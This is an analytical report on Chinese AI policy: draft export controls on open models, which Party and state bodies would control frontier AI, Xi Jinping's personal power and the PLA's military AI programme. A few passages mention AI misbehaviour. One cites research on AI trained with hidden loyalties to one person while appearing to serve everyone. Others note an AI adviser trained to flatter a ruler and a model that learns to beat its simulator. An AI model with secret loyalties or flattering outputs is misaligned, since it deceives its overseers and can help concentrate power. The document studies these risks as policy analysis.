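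Webster infers that officials did not think it unacceptably risky to release DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3. He doubts that they fear dissidents with open models. The best ones can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity, and anyone who used one to organise a movement would still have to reach people through platforms that check identities and monitor what users say. He thinks a model good enough at hacking to threaten Chinese interests is more likely to change officials' minds about open releases.

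It is unclear how close Chinese models are to that point. British and American government testers found Kimi K3 well behind the frontier at cyberattacks. But *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026), by the risk consultancy RANE, describes Z.ai's GLM 5.2 as almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software flaws. If that is right, Beijing has already tolerated the release of a fairly dangerous hacking tool. *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy* (Shen, 2026) cites Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego as saying that China might find models at the level of Mythos too dangerous to release, as the United States had.

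### From private talks to a public draft

Chinese officials were discussing limits before Xi spoke. At a May roundtable held by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court, the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed three levels of control. Developers of basic open models would only have to file paperwork. More advanced models would face security reviews and export controls, and companies would generally keep the most sensitive ones closed.

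On 7 July Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had been meeting Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, both open and closed. Officials also discussed treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences and limiting who could fund AI start-ups, according to the story, which The Straits Times carried as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Two of the three anonymous sources said officials were deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos against China. The limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether they would take effect.

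Nine days later, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the most capable open Chinese model yet, and it uploaded the weights on 27 July. Officials were actively thinking about the problem at the time and had a chance to stop the release, but they allowed it. This is better evidence of tolerance than Xi's speech.

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft list that would ban exports of 14 technologies and restrict exports of 26. Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI, and the rest cover solar power and biomedicine. 荣 (2026) sets out the AI thresholds in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang, and the commerce ministry's spokesperson explained the exemptions.

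| Treatment | Main AI technologies |
|---|---|
| Ban | Tools that use AI to write and mutate malicious code; models trained on China's "core data"; high-performance agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work |
| Licence | Tools that use AI to find software flaws; models trained on "important data"; models with at least 2 trillion parameters, at least 10²⁶ training operations or a place in the world's top ten; agents above set levels of planning, teamwork or tool use |
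| Automatic licence | New open releases; models that Chinese companies run on their own clouds abroad |
| No licence | Access through websites, apps or a link from the customer's software; small versions on a user's own device; technology already public |

A model needs a licence if it meets any of the tests for size, computation or rank. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to AKE's *China* (2026), and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 are also above 2 trillion. DeepSeek's V4 Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. The rule would barely affect the open versions of these models, because it exempts models that are already public. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so Baidu could not use that exemption to install it on a foreign customer's servers.

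The top-ten test is the most interesting of the three because it does not depend on how a company built its model. Even a small, efficient model would need a licence if it ranked in the top ten, and it might stop needing one if it dropped out. The ministries therefore seem to want a say over whichever models are currently best. But a new open release would get its licence automatically, which the spokesperson described as close to permission on filing.

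The draft would change much more for companies that want to sell themselves or their unpublished technology. 荣 connects the draft to Manus, the start-up that moved from China to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta. Beijing ordered Meta to undo the purchase in April 2026, and in August Manus said it was independent again. The exports that companies must now report include transfers of ownership, licences for foreigners to use Chinese technology and changes that put a foreigner in control. A government that wanted to stop another sale like Manus's would care about all of these, even if it didn't mind who downloaded Qwen.

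Beijing gives broader reasons for the revision. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports that the ministry called it routine and said it did not target any country. The ministry's stated aim was to keep AI that could attack power grids or defence networks away from people who would misuse it. The ban on malicious-code tools fits that aim well, but the top-ten test fits it less well because a model can top the rankings through harmless skills such as essay writing. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at Omdia, says in Chan Ho-Him's *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (2026) that the list could be a response to Western restrictions on AI and other technology.

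The ministry also promised "more convenience and support" for exports that members of the World AI Cooperation Organization need for joint projects. The diplomatic explanation predicts this promise, which is the clearest sign in the draft that Beijing wants to use AI to build friendly relations with other states, a fairly ordinary ambition for a large country.

### Registration and the wait for a final list

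Although the rules were not yet final, from 16 October companies had to register before exporting anything on the draft list. The commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) asks for the names of the exporter and recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected price. Some of these questions are hard to answer for a company that plans to release a model free online.

The process seems to have been quick. On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, said that DeepSeek and its competitor MiniMax had completed it. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) described this as state approval, which is probably an overstatement, because the ministry's announcement mentions no test that a company has to pass. Foreigners had already been using DeepSeek's models for nearly two years.

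MiniMax's registration covers some models it hasn't yet published, for both open release and licensing abroad, according to 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* (2026). So at least one company still expected to give new models away after the draft came out. The founder of a Chinese start-up that sells to foreign businesses told 财联社 that the example would help smaller companies, which had been holding back because they couldn't tell what was legal. However, state media chose which cases to publicise, and a company that had trouble registering would have been much less likely to make the news.

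The ministries stopped taking comments on 15 November and had apparently not published a final list by early December, so the registration rule remained in force. The most important part of the final list will be the automatic licence for open releases. If officials kept it for every model, the new rules would mostly concern paperwork and company sales, but removing it for models in the top ten would end the open release of China's best AI.

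Beijing controls the police and the courts, so it could already stop companies from releasing open models without publishing any rules. *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a Straits Times column by Catherine Thorbecke, takes the draft as a sign that Beijing wants everyone to know it has this power. But published rules with numerical thresholds at least let companies and their foreign customers know roughly what is allowed.

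### How Americans treat their own models

American companies and officials have controlled their best models more tightly than their Chinese counterparts have. The leading American companies keep their weights private, and Anthropic at first offered Mythos only to a small group of American organisations, amid fears that it could help people hack computers or make biological weapons.

On 12 June the Commerce Department went further and told Anthropic to deny foreigners access to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, Anthropic's model for the general public. According to RANE, Amazon had reported that researchers could get around Mythos 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not immediately check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the restrictions on Fable after Anthropic added new safeguards, and later lifted those on Mythos.

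In January 2025 the Biden administration also issued a general rule, which would have required licences to export the weights of closed models above a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations but exempted published weights. The Trump administration withdrew the rule two days before it was due to take effect. The Chinese draft uses the same threshold and also exempts models that are already public. China's commerce ministry says the draft takes account of international practice.

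In 2026 the American government did more than the Chinese government to cut foreigners off from models they were already using. Few people would conclude that Washington is seeking global dominance. It feared what hackers and foreign spies might do with the models, and Chinese officials may well have the same fear.

### What would a leading model show?

The models that Chinese companies have openly released so far were all behind the best American ones. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing them changes little, because most foreigners lack the chips to use them on a dangerous scale and the United States already has something better. A government with hostile aims could therefore allow these releases while giving up almost nothing, and might welcome the customers and goodwill. The releases are weak evidence of benign intentions, and they don't rule out that a company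 or the state is withholding a stronger model.

Authority to stop exports is equally weak evidence of hostile intentions. A government would want that authority even if it only meant to protect its own power stations from hackers, or to keep valuable companies at home.

The real test of Beijing's intentions would be whether it let a Chinese developer publish the weights of a model clearly better than any American one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government with limited aims would allow this 30% of the time, that one seeking dominance would allow it 5% of the time, and that the two kinds of government start out equally likely. If the developer published the weights, the chance that Beijing was seeking dominance would fall from 50% to about 14% (0.05 ÷ 0.35). If it did not, the chance would rise only to about 58% (0.95 ÷ 1.65).

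Publishing a leading model would be strong evidence about Beijing's aims. Withholding one would be weak evidence, because American companies withhold theirs for profit and safety, and a Chinese company that had caught up would have the same reasons. Alibaba's managers already prefer to sell their best work rather than publish it.

What happened to the withheld model would be more revealing. If the developer sold access to anyone who paid, it would be behaving much as American companies do now. It would be more reassuring still if Beijing told Washington about the model's dangers through the AI incident-reporting channel the two governments set up in September 2026. If the government instead hid the model's existence, cut off foreign customers and gave the army sole use of it, that would be much more alarming.

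Until recently, the release of even a leading model might have meant only that officials were slow to notice it. Webster thinks DeepSeek's success in January 2025 probably surprised many officials as much as it surprised foreigners. Developers now have to register such models before releasing them, so officials at least have a chance to object.

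## Would Xi Jinping or Party institutions control Chinese AI?

Registration gives officials a chance to object to a new model, but those officials could come from any of a dozen agencies, and someone above them could overrule them all. In practice, control of a powerful AI would belong to whoever could log in to it, change its training, or arrest the people who do. At DeepSeek, for example, the Party can arrest the engineers who run the models. If a Chinese laboratory built decisive AI, it would matter a great deal whether one man or a whole leadership ordered such arrests.

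### Who has a claim on AI?

No one below Xi is in charge of all of Chinese AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* calls the system "fragmented by design", because agencies check one another and Xi has divided the work among several senior leaders. The table lists the most recently reported head of each agency, as of 2026 unless another date is shown.

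| Body | Head | Hold over AI |
|---|---|---|
| Politburo Standing Committee | Xi Jinping | Settles the most important questions |
| Central Science and Technology Commission | Ding Xuexiang | Steers state research on AI and chips |
| Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission | Cai Qi | Oversees the Cyberspace Administration, which tests and registers models |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning ministry | Zheng Shanjie | Plans computing infrastructure and coordinates AI policy |
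| Science ministry | Yin Hejun | Funds research and advises the leadership |
| Industry ministry | Li Lecheng (June 2025) | Sets technical standards and promotes AI in factories |
| Public security and state security ministries | Wang Xiaohong and Chen Yixin (both 2022) | Police networks, look for software flaws and detain people |
| Provincial governments | Party secretaries chosen by Beijing | Offer money, land and power to local companies |
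| Companies | Founders and managers, such as Liang Wenfeng | Hold the weights and run the chips |

The two Party commissions outrank the ministries. Xi chaired the cyberspace commission until he gave the post to Cai, his chief of staff, according to the South China Morning Post's *Xi Jinping’s chief of staff is China’s new internet tsar, sources say*. Zheng, in *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology*, took Ding's appointment as a sign that Xi was delegating more. But both men owe their careers to Xi, since Ding was his secretary in Shanghai and Cai worked under him in two provinces. Xi can presumably take either job back.

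It is less clear who coordinates AI policy day to day. Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, reports that after ChatGPT appeared, the leadership put the NDRC in charge of coordinating AI policy but never announced the decision, and that outsiders can't tell how well the arrangement works. In 2024 several parts of the bureaucracy competed for control of a planned AI safety institute. The result was an association of existing organisations, and it is unclear whether it has any power of its own.

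Provincial governments also claim some control over AI companies. In March 2025 The Information reported that the government of Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, was screening investors before they could meet the company's managers.

None of these bodies specialises in judging how dangerous a frontier model is. Asia Society finds that in China, as in Washington, the agencies with authority lack the expertise to test models, which is found in institutions without that authority. If a Chinese company made a sudden breakthrough, its founder might therefore understand the new model days or weeks before any official with the power to arrest him.

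### How the state gets its way with a company

Party rules call for a Party cell in any company with at least three Party members. In state-owned companies, the Party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. A private company's cell usually does much less, mostly political study and recruitment. ByteDance had a Party committee by 2018, but the pressure on the company that April came from the media regulator, which forced it to close a popular joke app. The founder, Zhang Yiming, responded by apologising, promising to strengthen the Party's work in the company and saying he would increase the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000.

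Special shares, often called "golden shares", give the state a seat on a company's board. In 2021 a state-backed entity bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. A director can see the company's plans and object to them, which is useful for censorship, but does not decide what the engineers train day to day.

The 2017 National Intelligence Law requires all organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work, and to keep what they know of it secret. American officials often cite it as proof that any Chinese company would hand over its data. There seems to be no public case of an agency using the law to obtain an AI model, though the secrecy clause would help to hide such use. The law probably matters less than it seems to, because even without it, a company that refused a request from the state security ministry could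 not expect a court to protect it.

Officials have intervened more openly over chips. The Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration told ByteDance, Alibaba and others in September 2025 to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for China. The newspaper had also reported that DeepSeek, encouraged by officials, tried and failed to train a model on Huawei chips, so the state's power to block purchases did not ensure that the alternatives worked.

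Newtalk (2026), a Taiwanese news site, relays a Bloomberg report that some leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, have needed permission to go abroad since earlier in 2026. By September some of their spouses and children needed it too, even for short trips, although this was not a blanket ban. Regulations that took effect that month let the Chinese government stop people from leaving if they break technology export rules and endanger "industrial or technological security". The political scientist Chong Ja Ian says in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that the authorities can easily adjust such vague terms.

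Chinese authorities still had power over the founders of Manus, the start-up that Meta tried to buy, after they and their company had moved to Singapore. The NDRC summoned the founders to Beijing in March 2026. Officials questioned them about foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026).

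Detention is the harshest of these tools. Bao Fan, a banker who arranged many of China's largest technology deals, disappeared in February 2023, and his company later said he was cooperating with an investigation. The state can also block a company's plans without detaining anyone. In 2020 Jack Ma, Alibaba's co-founder, criticised financial regulators in a speech. Days later they halted a share sale by his payments company, Ant, that would have been the largest ever. The Wall Street Journal reported that Xi made that decision himself.

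All of this is better suited to stopping a company than to running one. In September 2026 the Cyberspace Administration was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' queries to Anthropic's Claude, according to a Gizmodo report cited by InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site. The agency would probably not have needed to investigate if it had controlled the two companies day to day.

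To turn a private laboratory into a tool of the state, Beijing would have to send its own people into the data centre, copy the model's weights and keep enough of the engineers working. No court could delay this, but the engineers could work slowly or hide what they knew, and officials who did not understand the model might not notice.

### How much of the power is Xi's own?

In 2018, China's legislature voted 2,958 to 2 to abolish the two-term limit on the presidency. That year, the political scientist Susan Shirk described a return to "personalistic" rule. Four years later, Xi filled the Standing Committee with allies, which Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics* calls "Maximum Xi". He has since purged many of the people he promoted. *China’s Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress* (Loo, 2026) cites an estimate by Chen Gang of the National University of Singapore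 that the Party has expelled about a fifth of the Central Committee's full members since 2022. Attendance at the committee's October 2026 meeting was the lowest in decades.

In *How Dictatorships Work* (2018), Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz score regimes on eight signs of personalist rule. Xi clearly shows one of them, control over appointments to the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top body. He probably shows another, personal control of the security services. A third, whether the Standing Committee merely approves his decisions, is hard to judge because it meets in secret. Two others are missing, since Xi did not found the Party and has no private militia outside the normal chain of command. His rule is more personal than that of any Chinese leader since Deng Xiaoping, and perhaps since Mao, but he still rules through a Party that existed long before he took power.

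Scholars who stress that organisation can cite a long tradition of research, including Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg's 1988 finding that much Chinese policy came out of bargaining among ministries and provinces that could not give one another orders. Some of this bargaining survives in AI. Beijing set up the National Data Administration in 2023 to open up the data that technology companies keep to themselves, but Asia Society reports that companies have resisted even its attempts to list what they hold.

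Ministries act on Xi's instructions. Within six weeks of his April 2025 speech to the Politburo on AI, the industry ministry had met to turn it into a work plan, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization Under Xi's 'New National System'*. It is harder to know how such plans are carried out. Anthony Saich of Harvard told Loo that Xi controls the political centre but remains frustrated with local officials who "feign compliance". Jean Christopher Mittelstaedt of the University of Zurich added that officials face punishment both for mistakes and for inaction, so they document everything and report the numbers their superiors want. Given those incentives, the AI Plus adoption targets look easy to meet on paper.

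Personal and institutional power can also be hard to separate. People's Daily's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026), the official account of the October meeting, credits "Xi Jinping Thought on Party Building" but says the Party escapes the historical cycle of rise and fall through its own "self-reform". Xi may well believe both claims. His father stayed devoted to the Party although it had persecuted him for years, according to Joseph Torigian's biography of him, *The Party's Interests Come First* (2025).

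This evidence suggests that Xi can decide any question he takes up but can't take up very many. Officials below him would decide whether a mid-sized model needs an export licence, while decisions about an AI that could overpower the United States would go straight to him. It is hard to name anyone in Beijing who could then refuse him access to that AI.

### What usually restrains a dictator

Milan Svolik, a political scientist at Yale, studied how dictators lose power in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012). Insiders removed 205 of the 303 dictators who fell by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, or about two-thirds, while popular uprisings removed about a tenth. The greatest threat to a dictator therefore comes from his own ministers, generals and police chiefs, and their ability to remove him is the main limit on what he does.

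In Svolik's theory, a ruler keeps trying to take power from these allies, and they can't always see him doing it. They threaten to rebel if they catch him. If he gets away with enough small grabs, the threat stops being credible and he becomes what Svolik calls an "established autocrat". The allies' choice comes down to a gamble. If they would gain *G* by winning and lose *L* by failing, and their chance of success is *p*, rebellion is worth the risk only when

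*p* > *L* ÷ (*G* + *L*).

An official who thinks prison or death would be four times as bad as victory would be good has reason to join a coup only if *p*, its chance of success, exceeds 80%. This helps explain why coups are rare even against hated rulers. Regular committee meetings and fixed terms make a ruler's power grab easier to see, so allies can object before it goes too far. Xi removed one of these warnings by ending the presidential term limit.

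AI could lower *p* a lot. Plotters have to talk to one another, and software that read every senior official's messages and tracked every car might expose them early. A ruler also needs people to carry out his orders, and some may refuse, as one general did before the Tiananmen massacre. If an order needs ten commanders, each with an independent 10% chance of refusing, the chance that all ten obey is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If machines do most of the work and only two people are needed, that chance rises to 81%. Software that replaced officials and censors would also remove people who can now delay an order or leak it.

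Geddes and her colleagues found that personalist dictatorships are more likely than other dictatorships to end violently and less likely to give way to democracy. AI that made a personalist dictator safer from his colleagues could entrench him for life. It would also make his regime more dangerous abroad if it removed the people who might talk him out of a war.

### Why Xi might not trust it

This argument assumes that the AI would work for the ruler, but other people would have to train it, maintain it and decide which alerts he sees. When Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues removed him as Soviet leader in October 1964, the head of the KGB, Vladimir Semichastny, was part of the plot. An AI that read his colleagues' messages could have warned Khrushchev in time to save him, but if it had reported to Semichastny, he could have withheld the warning.

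In 2012 The New York Times reported that officials working for Bo Xilai, the ambitious Party chief of Chongqing, had tapped a phone call to Hu Jintao, then China's leader. Minxin Pei argues in *The Sentinel State* (2024) that the Party guards against officials turning surveillance on its leaders by dividing the work among several agencies, so that no secret police chief can use it alone. A single AI that did all these agencies' work would remove that protection.

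The model might also have hidden loyalties. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that developers could train a system to serve one person while it appeared to serve everybody. Chinese rules require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" but offer little guidance on whom a model should obey if Xi and the rest of the Standing Committee disagreed. Xi would have good reason to check a model's loyalties, but he would have no reliable way to test them.

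A leader as suspicious as Xi might delay any system that could act against him. He might insist on several rival models, each controlled by a different agency, or on human approval at every step. These precautions would take time and computing power, which China can hardly spare if it is trying to overtake the United States. Xi's discipline campaign could slow research as well. Shengyu Wang of the Asia Society told Loo that innovation needs tolerance for failure, while officials now find that any misstep can be "personally ruinous".

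But fear of AI would probably slow some uses less than others. Xi has repeatedly misjudged the people he promoted, so he may be tempted to have software monitor the next group. Monitoring officials is cheap, needs no frontier model and gives the software no weapons. It would also weaken the restraint Svolik describes more than any other use would. Xi could therefore become much safer from his colleagues years before he trusted AI with anything else.

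### One ruler, a committee or a fight over the succession

A lone ruler with decisive AI could act fastest and with the fewest objections. The political scientist Jessica Weeks found in *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014) that personalist regimes start more conflicts than regimes in which a civilian elite can punish the leader, which are about as peaceful as democracies. A personalist ruler also tends to be told what he wants to hear, as Xi usually is at the Politburo's study sessions. An honest AI adviser could correct this, but the officials who supplied it would have a strong incentive to train it to flatter him.

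With a Party committee in control, more people could say no. The committee might also struggle to build decisive AI at all, since every member would have a ministry or province asking for chips. But committees can still be reckless, as when Japan's leaders collectively decided to attack Pearl Harbor in 1941, partly because none wanted to be the one who backed down. If a Chinese committee agreed to use AI against the United States, its decision might be harder to reverse than one made by Xi alone.

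The third possibility is a fight over who succeeds Xi. He will be 74 at the Party congress in the second half of 2027, and 14ymedio's *Xi prepara su cuarto mandato sin delfín y con la cúpula diezmada* (2026) notes that he has no heir. Before October's plenum, analysts speculated that he might revive Mao's title of Party chairman, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese Communist Party's fifth plenum* (2026), but the plenum's communiqué still calls him General Secretary. Tyler Jost and Daniel Mattingly argued in Foreign Affairs in 2025 that the succession question is already unsettling Chinese politics. Choosing an heir is difficult because one with real power could become Xi's rival, while a weak one might not survive Xi's death.

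In October 1976, less than a month after Mao died, his successor Hua Guofeng had four leading radicals arrested, including Mao's widow. Hua needed the help of Wang Dongxing, who commanded the leaders' bodyguards. In a future succession, the most important ally might be whoever ran the surveillance system or controlled access to the best AI model. A faction that feared arrest could be tempted to use an AI before anyone had tested it properly.

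Such a struggle would make a long campaign for global dominance less likely, because the contenders would be busy fighting one another and might split up the chips and engineers. It could also be the last real contest for power in China, if the winner used AI to prevent anyone from challenging him again.

Of the three, a secure lone ruler poses the greatest risk of global dominance, and China is closer to having one than it was ten years ago. The congress should show whether it is moving closer still. Ding now heads the science commission and Cai the cyberspace commission, and Cai will be 71 by then, three years past the customary retirement age. If Xi took over both commissions himself or gave them to one aide, he would give up some of the protection that dividing them provides.

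## What would the People's Liberation Army contribute?

A campaign to dominate other countries by force would need the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which has detailed plans for AI and a huge arsenal. But at the end of 2026 the PLA has very few experienced commanders, because Xi Jinping, who divides control of AI among his civilian aides to protect himself from them, has removed most of his generals for the same reason.

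### "Intelligentised" warfare

Chinese leaders describe the PLA's modernisation as moving from machines to networks and then to AI, and they call the last stage "intelligentisation". *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) links intelligentisation to the PLA's belief that information decides modern wars. Under its doctrine of "system destruction", the PLA would try to paralyse an enemy by hitting the sensors, communications and command posts its forces need to work together. The PLA wants AI to help find those targets and shorten the time between seeing one and firing at it.

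The longer it takes to analyze signals from a ship, the farther the ship can move. Suppose a satellite picks up a faint radar echo from an American destroyer and an underwater microphone picks up its propellers. If Chinese officers need two hours to match the signals, a ship moving at 30 knots could be 60 nautical miles away. If software matches them in a minute, the ship can have moved only half a nautical mile.

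The PLA has also asked suppliers for a system that could control more than 80 drones at once over distances of more than 200 miles. It wants software that finds and jams satellite signals. For propaganda, it has asked for a deepfake system that would collect material in at least ten languages and swap faces in videos.

In April 2024 Xi reorganised the forces that would run much of this. He replaced the Strategic Support Force, which had combined space, cyber and electronic warfare since the end of 2015, with three separate forces. The Aerospace Force operates satellites, the Cyberspace Force handles hacking, and the Information Support Force runs the networks that connect the rest of the PLA. All three answer directly to the Central Military Commission, the Party body that commands the PLA. An AI command system would depend on the Information Support Force's networks, which could make it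 one of the most important forces in the PLA.

### From wish list to working weapon

Most public evidence about the PLA's AI comes from its purchasing documents. Probasco and her colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected more than 9,000 unclassified AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, and read a large share of them. Most of the requests had small budgets, and many gave suppliers only three to six months. The researchers found no requests for major weapons and could not tell whether any of the projects produced something that worked.

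A companion study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), found 2,857 AI-related contract awards from the same two years, won by 1,560 organisations. Of the 338 organisations that had won at least two, nearly three-quarters were companies that did not report any state ownership. These companies won 764 contracts, more than state-owned companies or research institutions did. But the state-owned companies' contracts were worth about $747,000 on average, more than four times as much as the others'. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92 contracts, and CETC, a state-owned electronics group, won 90.

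The awards with a stated price totaled $535.5 million over the two years, perhaps a thousandth of China's military spending. Secret contracts are missing, so the true figure must be higher. The number of awards rose from 1,039 in May to December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024. On this evidence, the PLA is trying out a lot of AI cheaply, and it can now buy from hundreds of civilian companies as well as its traditional suppliers.

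The CSET data stops just before DeepSeek released R1. The best evidence for what came next is a report by two committees of the US House of Representatives. ChinaTechNews.com's *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) summarises it. The committees cite procurement records in which the PLA sought servers able to run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen for a command system. Other uses were more mundane, such as writing medical records. The committees also reported that people linked to a military cyber-intelligence unit had repeatedly visited the headquarters of Zhipu, the AI developer also called Z.ai, but what they discussed is not publicly known.

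The PLA hardly needs such visits to get a good model. Anyone can download Qwen, and the PLA has explored running several Chinese models on networks cut off from the internet. Chinese military researchers have also used American models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, to train defence systems, according to *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026).

Demonstrations are better evidence than requests, but they are still weak evidence of performance in war. Defense One (2025) describes "Aiwu LLM+", a system from a laboratory at the People's Armed Police Engineering University that uses language models to help commanders plan tasks. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the PLA displayed large underwater drones and uncrewed combat aircraft. The parade showed that the machines existed, but not how well they would find a target while an enemy jammed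 their signals.

The evidence is weakest on how much AI the PLA regularly uses. Meia Nouwens concludes in *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2025) that outsiders can't measure this accurately. She can see AI in uncrewed systems, but PLA researchers themselves think AI command of the battlefield is a long way off. In a March 2026 article in Foreign Affairs, however, Probasco and her colleagues argued that the PLA's AI programme is further along than most observers assume. Their documents support them on how broadly and quickly the PLA is experimenting, but a request for a submarine-detecting algorithm also suggests that the PLA does not yet have one it is happy with.

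The PLA is formidable even without AI. In its latest annual report on Chinese military power, from December 2025, the Pentagon called the recent buildup "historic" (Noury, 2025, *China's military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says*). The Pentagon also wrote that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. A consultancy found that China now spends more on military equipment each year than the United States does, CBS News reported in December 2026 (*China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*).

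### Doubts inside the army

Chinese defence experts have long worried about whether military AI would work. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) collected their complaints. The experts thought the PLA managed its data badly, lacked good enough sensors and had weak testing standards. They also doubted that its networks would survive a high-intensity war, or that it could build AI its officers could trust. American officers share some of these worries.

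More recent evidence comes from PLA Daily, the military's own newspaper. *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) draws on a search of more than 145,000 of its articles from 2018 to mid-2026. The number that mentioned AI or uncrewed systems rose from 967 in 2018 to 2,513 in 2025. The number insisting that a human commander must have the final say rose proportionally faster, from 45 to 153. Writers also worried more about data, and one warned that a model with skewed training data might direct fire at secondary targets.

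Lim found no article in PLA Daily that connects false reporting by officers with bad data in AI, though the newspaper discusses both. An officer who has watched his superiors disappear has good reason to exaggerate how ready his unit is. If his report goes into an AI system, Beijing will get an inflated assessment of the unit's readiness. Lim admits that the editors may see the problem and be unable to print it, because doing so would mean blaming Xi's purges.

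This should damage some kinds of AI far more than others. Software that advises a commander on whether to start a war would rely heavily on officers' reports, but software that recognises ships in satellite images would rely mainly on the images. The PLA could therefore become very good at finding targets while its leaders remained badly misinformed about their own army.

Combat would expose some of the false reports, but China has not fought a major war since its conflict with Vietnam in 1979. *China's military suffers from 'peace disease' despite massive spending on weapons* (Ma, 2026) notes that it performed relatively poorly even then. The PLA tries to learn from other countries' wars instead. *Learning Without Bleeding* (Lee and Bondar, 2026) traces how it uses lessons from the drone war in Ukraine to change its training, purchases and forces. Nouwens expects the PLA to use AI simulations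 to train inexperienced troops and to produce data for a future "command brain". But simulations lack the chaos of real combat, as FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots* (2025) points out, and an AI trained on them might learn mostly how to beat the simulator.

Corruption makes all of this worse. *Peace Disease*, a CSIS study by Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026), lists defective weapons, false training certificates and invented maintenance records among corruption's likely effects. A planning system that relied on those records might assign a target to a missile that would fail to launch.

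### The emptied high command

Xi's purge of the PLA has gone much further than the few famous cases. Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026), in *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think*, counted 36 generals and lieutenant generals whom the Party had officially purged since 2022. Another 65 had gone missing from meetings they should have attended, which often means an investigation. Of the 47 officers who were full generals in 2022 or were promoted to that rank later, 41 are in one of these two groups. The Rocket Force, which controls China's land-based nuclear missiles, has lost all four of its past commanders.

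The most important case came on 24 January 2026, when the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the PLA's top general, and Liu Zhenli, the head of its Joint Staff Department. The state formally removed Zhang Youxia from the Central Military Commission in August, according to CNA's *China removes ex-top general Zhang from Central Military Commission* (2026). Only two of the commission's seven members remain, Xi and General Zhang Shengmin. The Party promoted Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo in October, but he made his career investigating other officers and has never commanded troops in the field.

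Posts lower down are a little better filled. In February 2026 Lin and colleagues could confirm permanent holders for only 11 of 52 key posts, with acting officers in another 23. CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reports that by August new full generals had taken over key commands, though many other senior posts still seemed to have only acting or unconfirmed holders.

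Xi's purges seem to have slowed the PLA's large exercises. In 2024, the PLA twice began large drills around Taiwan within three or four days of something Taipei had done to anger Beijing. In 2025, after Xi had purged several commanders responsible for Taiwan, it took 19 and 12 days to begin equivalent drills, and it did not announce the name of the first until the second day. It also held only six exercises with Russia that year, down from 14. Four drills are a very small sample, and diplomacy could explain some of the delay. Routine activity near Taiwan and Japan increased in 2025, so the purges seem to have hurt complicated operations more than simple ones.

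### Instrument, rival or brake?

The Party has an elaborate system for keeping the PLA loyal. Each senior commander works beside a political commissar of roughly equal rank, who makes sure the unit follows the Party. Separate departments handle political education and investigate officers, and Xi has the final say as chairman of the Central Military Commission. Jones and colleagues think shared command could cause confusion and slow reactions in a war. An expert quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Not 10 Feet Tall* adds that commanders who need so many approvals have little reason to show initiative. The Party accepts these drawbacks because it cares more about loyalty than about fighting well.

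That makes the PLA an unlikely rival for control of a powerful AI, at least while Xi is in charge. The PLA has its own servers and copies of open models, and its soldiers could physically seize a data centre. But a general who wanted to use any of these against Xi would need other officers to follow him. PLA Daily accused Zhang Youxia and Liu of having "seriously trampled on" Xi's authority as chairman, and some observers suspect that Xi thought Zhang had too much influence. Troops near a data centre would matter much more in a struggle over the succession, with no chairman whom everyone obeyed.

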